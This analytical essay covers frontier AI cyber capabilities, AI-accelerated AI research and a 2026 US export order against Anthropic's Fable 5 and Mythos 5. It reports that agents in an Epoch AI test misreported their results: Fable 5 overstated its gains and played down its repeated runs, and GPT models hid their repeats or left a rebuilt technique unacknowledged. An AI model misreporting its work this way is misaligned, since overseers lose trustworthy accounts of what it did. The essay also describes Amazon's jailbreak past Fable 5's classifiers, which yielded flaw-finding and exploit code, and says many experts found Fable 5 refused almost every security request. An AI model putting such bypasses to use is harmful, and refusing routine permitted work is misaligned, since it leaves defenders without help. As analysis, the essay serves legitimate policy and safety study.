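Anthropic expected others to have Mythos Preview's abilities before long and wanted defenders to use the time until then to repair the flaws the model found. It never argued that it could keep those abilities from attackers for good.

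How much a head start helps defenders depends on how quickly they can repair flaws. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and that defenders have it for five months before attackers get anything as good. If maintainers can fix 200 flaws a month, they can fix all of them in that time, and keeping attackers away for another five years would add nothing. If they can fix only 50 a month, 750 flaws would remain after five months, and fixing all 1,000 would take twenty months. In that case, a government would do better to pay for more maintainers than to look for a stricter control.

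Programmers keep introducing new flaws, and a better model finds ones that its predecessor missed. Many hospitals and factories are also slow to install repairs. A published repair can help attackers, because they can learn from it where to look on machines that nobody has updated. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, thinks AI favours attackers for now, because defenders cannot yet use it as freely.

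Still, the head start seems to have done some good. Horne said in November that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand the month before. Not all of these fixes are due to Mythos Preview, since other companies' models find flaws too.

AISI found that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones on cyber tasks by 6 to 10 months in 2025, and that the gap had narrowed by July 2026. Export restrictions could therefore realistically delay access to these capabilities by a few months, but denying access permanently would require control over open-weight models that others have already released.

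The approach also requires developers to let defenders use the dangerous abilities, which is difficult. In August OpenAI offered vetted defenders two levels of access. The lower level gave them GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual external filters, but the model itself still answered only 2 per cent of requests for advanced security work, against 1.5 per cent for the ordinary version. The higher level gave them a special model that answered 95 per cent, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). In October Anthropic expanded its own scheme to three levels and moved the Glasswing members to one called Specialized Access.

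Nationality is a poor basis for deciding who should get early access to the model. All eleven launch partners in Glasswing are based in the United States. Their updates protect customers everywhere, so a hospital in Warsaw benefits when Microsoft repairs Windows. But the hospital may also run Polish software that no American company will examine, and the firm that wrote it can use the model to look for flaws only if it is given access.

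## The evidence that models can help build their successors

On 4 June 2026, Anthropic published figures on how much of its research and engineering its models were doing. Eight days later, the Commerce Department issued its order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order was about hacking, but the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* considers the figures arguably the more important news.

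Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* combines public tests with internal company data. Anthropic concluded that AI was already speeding up AI development. It wrote that no system could yet design and develop its own successor, and that such a system was not inevitable but could arrive sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

People often confuse three claims: that AI writes most of a laboratory's code, that AI speeds up the laboratory's progress, and that AI could build its successor without people. A company can have very good evidence for the first and almost none for the third.

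### Who does the work

In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its main codebase. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. The May figure is probably an underestimate, because Anthropic counted any line it could not trace to Claude as written by someone else. Anthropic's leaders have given figures of 90 per cent or more, but those include scripts and experimental code.

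In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer also merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warned that this "is almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", since it measures quantity and not quality. Some of the extra code also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years to do this, but without Claude the company would probably have left most of those errors unfixed, so the fixes didn't save four years of work.

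Anthropic's evidence on quality is weaker. Many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by the middle of 2026, though some disagreed. On the most open-ended programming tasks, Claude's success rate, as judged by another copy of Claude, reached 76 per cent in May, up 50 percentage points in six months.

Building a model also involves choosing experiments, running them and interpreting the results. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated that Claude led about 26 per cent of all the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

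*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how Anthropic measured AI's role in its own work. Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into categories, with 378 at the finest level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model rated each kind on a six-level scale, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the level just below full autonomy, AI does most of the task from a general instruction and people only supervise. More than 90 per cent of the work involved at least collaboration with AI, and none of it was fully autonomous.

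The scale comes from Epoch AI, which also made its own list of tasks. Its *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* divides the work of a frontier laboratory into more than sixty tasks and rates how far current AI automates each. Epoch AI described this as a first attempt and asked readers to point out missing tasks.

Anthropic's 26 per cent figure warrants more caution than its figure for code. A computer can check who wrote a line of code, but deciding who "led" a piece of research takes judgement, and Anthropic used a Claude model to rate work done by Claude models. If the ratings followed the same standard in February and August, the steep rise is more informative than the 26 per cent itself. A share of the work is also different from a share of the time or of the importance. Claude might lead a quarter of the work and hardly affect when the next model is finished, if other parts of the work take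 most of the time.

### Whether the laboratory moves faster

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Many respondents may not have thought hard about the question, and METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, had found that programmers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

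Even if the staff were right, the laboratory would not have advanced four times as fast, because researchers still had to wait for experiments to finish and check the additional code. Anthropic noticed that human review had become a bottleneck once Claude was writing so much code. The general principle, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law, is that the time taken by the other parts of a process limits the gain from speeding up one part.

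By August, Anthropic believed that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Staff output could have quadrupled without overall progress doubling, but people disagree about how the two are related. Anthropic had estimated that doubling overall progress through its staff's productivity would take a gain roughly ten times larger than the one it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this. Its guess is that progress would double once AI made the staff's own work about five times faster, and it reads another group's forecasting model as implying about eight times. On those figures, a true fourfold gain in March would have put Anthropic fairly close to doubling its pace. Either the staff overestimated their gain or the laboratory was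 already moving considerably faster, and a poll cannot show which explanation is correct.

Google DeepMind reached a more sceptical conclusion about itself. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some parts of the work while people remained involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still steered or contributed to about 88 per cent of code changes. Decrypt also reported that Google's internal index of its models' ability had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

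This is better evidence about speed than a poll, because Google looked at what the laboratory produced. It is still not conclusive. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, AI might have kept progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed. But Google's figures do not support a restriction justified by a laboratory's acceleration.

Within seven weeks of that finding, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, seemed to contradict it. He told the *Financial Times* in an interview of 29 November that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Google had released four versions of Gemini 4 between 13 October and 18 November. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, added that Kavukcuoglu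 did not claim the process ran by itself and that he said people would keep overseeing it.

The conflict is partly about definitions. Kavukcuoglu used "recursive self-improvement" for AI that helps researchers design, train and debug the next model, while Anthropic uses it for a system that does the whole job alone. Google's October finding was about the speed of the entire process, so AI could have helped with many parts of Gemini 4, and helped Google release versions more often, without making the underlying research much faster. Something may also have changed in those weeks, but Kavukcuoglu was describing a successful product line to a newspaper and gave no measurement to compare with the October one.

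### Whether a model could do it alone

Models are already very good at research tasks with a fixed goal and an automatic score. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to make code that trains a small AI run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. Anthropic cautioned that the size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the original code is, and warned against expecting the same gain in real training.

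In another experiment, Anthropic gave the models more freedom. A team of Claude agents designed all their own experiments to study how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one, an open question in AI safety. Anthropic measured progress in closing the gap between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing.

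However, humans had chosen the problem and the scoring method. Anthropic also chose small models so that each training run would take less than two hours, which let the agents try an idea, see its score and try again many times. That is rarely possible at the frontier, where one training run can occupy thousands of chips for months. The result did not carry over cleanly to the much larger models that Anthropic sells.

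Anthropic also tested Claude's judgement about what to do next in research. It picked out 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had chosen badly, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked for a next step. A different copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged the suggestions. It preferred Mythos Preview's to the human's 64 per cent of the time, up from 51 per cent for Opus 4.5 five months earlier. In another 127 cases, where the human had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. The improvement between models is evidence of progress, but the 64 per cent does not mean that Claude has better research judgement than Anthropic's staff, because Anthropic deliberately chose those cases for the human's mistakes.

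Two outside groups tested whether agents could carry out a research project from start to finish. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test by Epoch AI that required agents to invent a new training technique. Epoch AI gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 each 3,000 hours on a graphics processor, with no internet access. It compared their results with a technique from a recent paper by human researchers, which neither model had seen.

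Neither model came close to matching the human technique's gain. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 per cent of it, but its method slowed training, and Epoch AI put the figure at 15 per cent after adjusting for this. The method also seemed to copy earlier work. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance, though it claimed otherwise in its write-up. Both models repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. GPT-5.6 Sol left its own repeats out of its write-up.

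Two newer models did better, but probably because they had learned about the human technique in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the technique, without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it but stopped after several failed experiments. Neither model matched the original result even with this knowledge, so the models have trouble carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them.

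In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set a harder task, with no score for the agent to improve. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers by human researchers, both submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to write a publishable paper on each question, with $3,000 of credit for using the model, additional credit for computing, and unrestricted web access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as they would any submission.

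They rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed sensible directions, much like those the authors had taken. But they abandoned those ideas after testing them on small or artificial datasets. Within ten hours both agents had dropped their most ambitious aims, and neither changed course much afterwards. The agents spent less than half of their credit. When automated reviewers pointed out weaknesses, the agents added caveats to their conclusions but did not change the research. A repeat on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software produced nearly all the same faults.

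The test covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* acknowledges that members of the team were already known for a particular position in the debate about self-improvement, so they recruited collaborators who disagreed with them. The verdicts were clear enough that bias probably doesn't explain them, but two failures are weak evidence of how often a stronger model would succeed.

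Both outside tests mainly used models that their developers have since replaced. METR tracks progress by estimating the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. That length rose from about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6 two years later. Anthropic expected that, if the trend held, models could complete tasks of several weeks in 2027. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the abilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

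The newest models still fall short in ordinary professional work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee. Epoch AI studies AI and does not build frontier models, so the result is only indirect evidence about whether a model can build its successor.

The main disagreement is about how much open-ended research a laboratory needs. Anthropic argues that field-changing ideas arrive years apart, and that most progress comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. If so, a model without good judgement could still speed up most of the work, as long as people chose the direction. AI as Normal Technology expects quick gains where a computer can score the result, such as making existing systems more efficient,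 but doubts that these will add up to explosive progress. Google's index has stayed steady, which supports those doubts for now. However, the two tests show only that agents could not yet replace researchers, and Anthropic had never claimed that they could.

### What a faster laboratory gains

The introductory example of a growing lead assumed that a model made research 20 to 40 per cent faster. A toy calculation, again with invented figures, shows what a doubling would do. One unit of progress is what the follower achieves in a month without the tool, and the leader starts six units ahead:

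lead after a year = 6 + 12 × (leader's speed − follower's speed)

| Toy case | Leader's speed | Follower's speed | Lead after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither has the tool | 1 | 1 | 6 months |
| Only the leader has it | 2 | 1 | 18 months |
| Both have it | 2 | 2 | 6 months |
| Only the leader has it, but experiments take half the time | 1.6 | 1 | 13.2 months |
| Only the leader has it, but half its extra progress leaks | 2 | 1.5 | 12 months |

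If the tool doubles research speed and only the leader has it, the lead grows by 12 months in a year. If the follower has it too, the lead does not grow, and it shrinks in calendar time because a follower working at double speed can make six months' worth of progress in three. This is why the argument for withholding the tool appeals to governments. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* similarly argues that whichever company automates research first could gain a decisive advantage, so each has a reason to take people out of the process. Anthropic would like a slowdown to be possible, but the same pressure makes it hard to agree on one.

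The simple sum leaves out the limits of computing power. Suppose that half of a laboratory's time goes on experiments that AI cannot shorten, and that AI makes all the other work four times as fast, the figure from Anthropic's poll. The overall speed is then:

1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 4) = 1.6

That would fit Anthropic's statement in August that its research was significantly faster but not twice as fast, though the share of time spent on experiments is invented. Even if AI did all the other work instantly, research would only be twice as fast. A trailing developer with few chips may spend an even larger share of its time waiting for experiments, and would then gain less from the same model. This is one reason some people would rather deny a rival chips than models.

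The easy improvements may also run out. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* compares research to an orchard where AI picks the low fruit first. It cites an experiment by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which agents improved the training of a small model. The useful changes were mostly small adjustments to existing settings, which Karpathy called real but not yet novel research. If the leader's doubled speed lasted only six months before the easy gains ran out, its lead after a year would be 12 months instead of 18. The follower would still have those gains to make. But each new model may reach improvements that its predecessor could not, in which case the leader's speed would keep rising.

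Nobody knows which effect is stronger. Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, asked how much a million AIs, all better than the best human researchers, would speed up progress. They concluded that the debate rests on weaker data and assumptions than most people realise.

Followers also learn from the leader, because researchers publish papers and change employers, and because a follower can train its own model on a leading model's answers (distillation). If the follower picks up half of the leader's extra progress as it happens, the lead grows by six months in a year instead of 12. The toy calculation also assumes that the follower could not get a similar tool from anyone else.

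No laboratory's evidence yet supports the doubled speed in the table. In August, Anthropic put its own acceleration below that, and Google found no significant acceleration. A restriction based on AI research would therefore depend on a prediction about what later models will do. Waiting for proof is also risky, because the lead matters most if research accelerates quickly. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, judged that extreme scenarios might be difficult to detect or rule out in advance. It noted that outsiders depend almost entirely on what companies choose to release, and the companies decide what to measure.

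### The laboratories' own thresholds

The large laboratories have written rules about how much research ability in a model should worry them. The versions that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published in 2025 define it in quite different ways:

| Company | Measured by the work a model can do | Measured by the speed of progress |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "High": as useful as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | "Critical": a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
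| Anthropic | Fully automates the job of an entry-level researcher who works remotely | Dramatically accelerates the growth of models' effective computing power |
| Google DeepMind | Fully automates any Google team working to improve AI, at about the same cost | Substantially accelerates AI progress compared with historical rates |

OpenAI would also call a model Critical if it amounted to a superhuman research scientist. OpenAI's High threshold is by far the easiest to reach, because it requires only an excellent assistant, not a replacement for a researcher. Google's threshold for automation is much harder to reach than Anthropic's, because a model would have to do the work of a whole team of experienced researchers rather than that of a new recruit.

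The thresholds for speed also differ widely. A laboratory that had doubled its pace would fall well short of OpenAI's fivefold figure but might meet Google's standard, which gives no number. In August 2026, Anthropic compared its own pace with a doubling. Two companies with identical evidence could therefore disagree about whether they had a dangerous model, and a government's choice of definition would affect how early it acted.

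None of the thresholds depends on the share of code that AI writes, the figure that companies quote most often. The tests by Epoch AI and by Kirgis and colleagues are relevant to the thresholds for automation. Checking a threshold for speed requires measuring the whole laboratory, as Google attempted to do, and an outsider cannot do that without the company's records.

The companies' plans called for stronger protection of a model's weights once it reached one of these levels, but not for excluding foreign customers. A foreign laboratory with a paid account could therefore still use the model in its research unless the company's terms of sale or a government prevented it.

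## The June 2026 order to cut off foreign users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department issued an order to cut off foreign users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), this was the first time the US government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier model. Officials and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the flaw behind the order was. Outsiders cannot easily judge who is right because the main evidence, a paper by Amazon researchers, is not public.

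### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic released both models on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share one underlying model but have different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted partners in Project Glasswing for defensive work. Fable 5 went on general sale with the strongest safeguards the company had ever used.

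The most important safeguards are classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block the answer when a request looks like a dangerous hacking task. Classifiers sometimes miss dangerous requests and block harmless ones. To miss fewer dangerous ones, Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, a buffer it calls the "safety margin".

In a later post, Anthropic sorted security work into four groups. It wants to block work that mainly helps attackers, such as writing ransomware. It also blocks work that security professionals have legitimate reasons to do but that could cause great harm, such as writing exploits, until it can better check who is asking. It considers finding flaws that other models can already find low-risk, but still blocks much of this work as a safety margin. It wants to allow routine work, such as repairing known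 flaws. The June dispute was largely about which of these groups of tasks the jailbreak had made available.

Before the launch, Anthropic and outside testers, including the US government and the UK AI Security Institute, had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards. None found a "universal" jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic had warned that narrower jailbreaks were probably unavoidable.

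### The order and its withdrawal

Within two days of the release, Amazon's researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Amazon notified Anthropic, and on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Herrera and Nolan's sources said that Jassy had raised the issue on a scheduled call with the White House about something else. A source for Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) said that the administration had asked Amazon for feedback. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models.

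Senior officials met on the morning of Friday 12 June and then spoke to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in three calls. At 5.21 that afternoon the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required a licence before Anthropic could provide Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere, and it threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees. By 10 p.m. the company had taken both models offline for everyone, including Americans, because it could not check its users' nationality in real time.

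Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday. Chris Fall of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) held technical meetings there, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Herrera and Nolan reported that the talks had stalled by Tuesday 16 June. The talks then resumed.

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the list included more than 100 American companies and government agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

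The second letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. For four days, Anthropic's foreign staff could lawfully use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, but needed a licence for Fable 5. This arrangement had some logic, since the government could vet a hundred institutions but not the general public. Lutnick withdrew all the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day.

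### A serious jailbreak or a minor one

David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump and formerly his AI czar, gave the fullest public defence of the order in a post on 13 June. He wrote that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak of the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos, and that Amodei had refused the administration's request to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks argued that a bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon can hardly be minor, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). A White House official told Politico that the National Security Agency (NSA) had looked at Amazon's findings, and that officials felt they had "proof".

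On the night of the order, Anthropic said the technique had revealed a few minor flaws that were already publicly known. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to everyone. The statement did not mention the exploit code, which Anthropic acknowledged on 30 June.

By then Anthropic had also tested other models. It reported that weaker ones, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. All eight models it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

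These tests are strong evidence that the specific results in Amazon's paper were not dangerous. They are weaker evidence that the technique was safe, because it might have extracted something worse from Fable 5 if Amazon's researchers had tried it on harder targets. Anthropic says the technique reached only into the safety margin, where the classifiers block routine defensive work out of caution. That may well be right, but most outsiders have only the company's description of the paper. One exception is the security expert Katie Moussouris, who had reviewed the paper and signed an open letter against the order, according to *Cybersecurity vets protest ‘dangerous’ US government ban on Anthropic’s most powerful models* (2026).

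Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate. But Jassy was worried about all frontier models, which fits Anthropic's claim that the problem was not unique to Fable 5.

The two sides also disagreed about whether Anthropic had a chance to avoid the order. A senior White House official told Politico that the administration had turned to export controls only after "begging them for hours to work with us". A person close to Anthropic replied that nobody had begged or even asked, and that the White House had given the company 90 minutes to take the models down without giving details of the threat. Someone on Anthropic's side said that Amodei was on the phone by about 1.15 p.m., roughly four hours before the letter arrived, which would leave time for both a long argument and a 90-minute deadline. The accounts agree that Amodei did not take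 the model down, and Politico's official sources said that he had asked for more time and information.

A person close to Anthropic told Freifeld and Shepardson that government officials had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*).

### How the government decided

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), answered questions about the order before the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 14 July. He would not confirm or deny that Jassy had raised the alarm. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that such assessments belonged elsewhere in the Commerce Department and named CAISI, according to S&P Global (2026).

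Kessler confirmed that the order had not gone through interagency review. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but he said an is-informed letter does not need their formal sign-off. An application for a licence to export Fable 5 would therefore have gone through a more formal review than the order that made the licence necessary.

His testimony is compatible with the reports about Jassy. Jassy's call could have prompted an evaluation, and the government was already worried about who had the models. According to Herrera and Nolan, the Washington Post had reported that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. But if officials had cleared the model for release on Tuesday, as Anthropic's side says, they completed any new evaluation of the jailbreak about a day after Jassy spoke to Bessent.

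CAISI's role is awkward for the government. Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested both the original safeguards and the new ones and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If this is accurate, the body that Kessler named as the government's assessor thought well of safeguards that officials had found inadequate. But CAISI may have been worried in June and changed its mind after testing, and even strong safeguards can have a serious flaw.

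Four members of the House, two from each party, had asked Lutnick on 18 June for the evaluations behind the decision. They also asked whether only one model had the worrying ability, and whether the department had judged every model by the same standard (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Kessler did not answer these questions in his testimony. He called the restrictions a step towards objective, government-wide standards for reviewing frontier models (Swift, *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*, 2026). This suggests that no such standards existed when Lutnick sent the letter.

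### What changed before the order ended

The main technical change was a new classifier, which Anthropic trained while working with the government. It blocks the technique in Amazon's paper more than 99 per cent of the time. When it blocks a request, it notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8, a weaker model. But it also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often, and Anthropic did not say how much more.

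Even a low rate of false alarms can matter, because nearly all requests are harmless. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users send a million coding requests and 100 are attempts to use the technique. A classifier that catches 99 per cent of the attempts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other requests would stop 99 attempts and divert about 10,000 harmless requests to a weaker model, or roughly 100 for every attempt it stops.

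Anthropic found that other models, including Opus 4.8, could identify the same flaws and write the same exploit demonstration. When Fable 5 blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead, so the user may get much the same help unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards intervene. The new classifier therefore makes sense mainly as a precaution in case the technique can unlock more of Fable 5's abilities, because it does very little to prevent the results reported in Amazon's paper.

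Anthropic also made several commitments. It promised to:

- give government testers early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards;
- tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse;
- set up teams and reserve computing power for joint research;
- work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

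Some of this was already happening, since Anthropic had worked with the government on testing before release for nearly two years. In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had committed to report malicious activity and cooperate on future models. He also reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed, as Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported. Nobody has explained publicly which of these changes persuaded the department. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted at the time that the deciding factor was unclear.

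### A scale for jailbreaks

Neither side in June could point to an agreed measure of how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since drafted one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The draft by Anthropic scores a jailbreak on four points:

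| Criterion | What raises the score |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker can do much more than with existing tools |
| Breadth | The technique works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning the technique into an attack takes little skill or effort |
| Discoverability | Attackers can easily learn the technique |

The scores add up to a provisional level, which assessors may raise but not lower. A jailbreak that scores zero on capability gain is CJS-0 whatever its other scores. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw first would have been serious. The same jailbreak today would score zero on capability gain, because every scanner can detect Log4Shell.

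The scale would not have settled the argument in June. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding gave attackers nothing new, so it would presumably rate CJS-0. Sacks thought the bypass gave access to Mythos's full abilities, so he would have rated the capability gain near the top. Still, the scale would have made clear that they needed to test whether the technique gets anything out of Fable 5 that an attacker cannot get elsewhere. The scale was written mainly by a company that sells the models it will rate, so a government would be wise to do its own scoring.

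### What a rival would have gained

The premise called Rival's gain is that a rival state would benefit a good deal from the model. Freifeld and Shepardson reported that Lutnick's letter of 12 June cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter did not say what those services could do with the models.

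The public evidence of such a gain is poor for Fable 5. A Chinese agency could have downloaded Kimi K2.7 and, if Anthropic's tests are right, found the same flaws without any jailbreak. The government may have had better evidence, from the NSA or from other companies, but it has not published any. Three people familiar with the government's thinking told Politico that Amazon was not the only company to raise concerns.

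The case for cutting off foreign users is stronger for Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws. But a jailbreak of Fable 5 doesn't make Mythos 5 more dangerous, because Mythos 5 users already have the abilities that Fable's safeguards block. The risk from Mythos 5 depends on who uses it, and officials had some reason to worry about that. Tom's Hardware reported that unauthorised outsiders had gained access to the restricted Mythos model in April, using information from a data breach. The administration also suspected that a South Korean telecommunications company with access to Mythos had ties to China. News reports named SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China.

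Officials also considered export controls over the Korean company but held off after Anthropic revoked its access, according to *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026). A much narrower measure had therefore dealt with that case a few weeks earlier. For a model with a short list of users, the government could have asked for particular users to be removed. It did something close to this on 26 June, after first cutting off all foreign users.

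In Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, an official also justified the order by saying the models had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. This argument, that defenders need a head start, is the most coherent defence of a short restriction. However, the order also cut off the Glasswing partners, who were using Mythos 5 to look for flaws, for two weeks. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

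Restricting only foreigners was a poor fit for the risk from the jailbreak, which American criminals could have used as easily as Russian spies. Officials had wanted the model off the market, but an export control gave them power only over foreign users. They got the complete shutdown they had asked for because Anthropic could not tell which customers were foreign. If it had been able to verify nationality, Americans would have kept using a model that the government considered unsafe.

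### What the order cost

In an open letter released on 14 June, more than 100 security experts argued that the order would help America's adversaries more than it hurt them. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, led the effort. The signatories included executives and engineers from Adobe, Google and Zoom and a former head of responsible AI at the NSA. SC Media counted 126 names when it reported on the letter.

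The cybersecurity executives wrote that Mythos-class models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that the bypass allowed only a kind of code checking that defenders need. They added that Chinese models were only months behind and that the Chinese government probably had better ones it had not made public. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions* that they also asked for an open and scientific process for judging such risks in future.

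Zack Korman, a co-founder of an AI security start-up, noticed a weakness in the letter at the time. If foreign spies gain little from the models because they are not uniquely good, defenders also lose little without them. Korman added that most defenders could not use Mythos anyway, because it was reserved for Glasswing's roughly 200 members. Many of the experts who tried Fable 5 said it refused almost every request related to security. The direct harm to cyber defence was therefore probably smaller than the signatories claimed, and it fell mainly on the Glasswing partners. Those outside the United States fared worst. All the organisations on the list of 26 June were American, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), and Anthropic was still negotiating access for its international partners when the order ended.

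The order also disrupted work inside the United States, where foreign employees of American companies lost their right to use the models. It covered Anthropic's own foreign researchers for two weeks, while the company was trying to build a better safeguard for Fable 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reported that a customer with staff in Canada had gone to court over the order.

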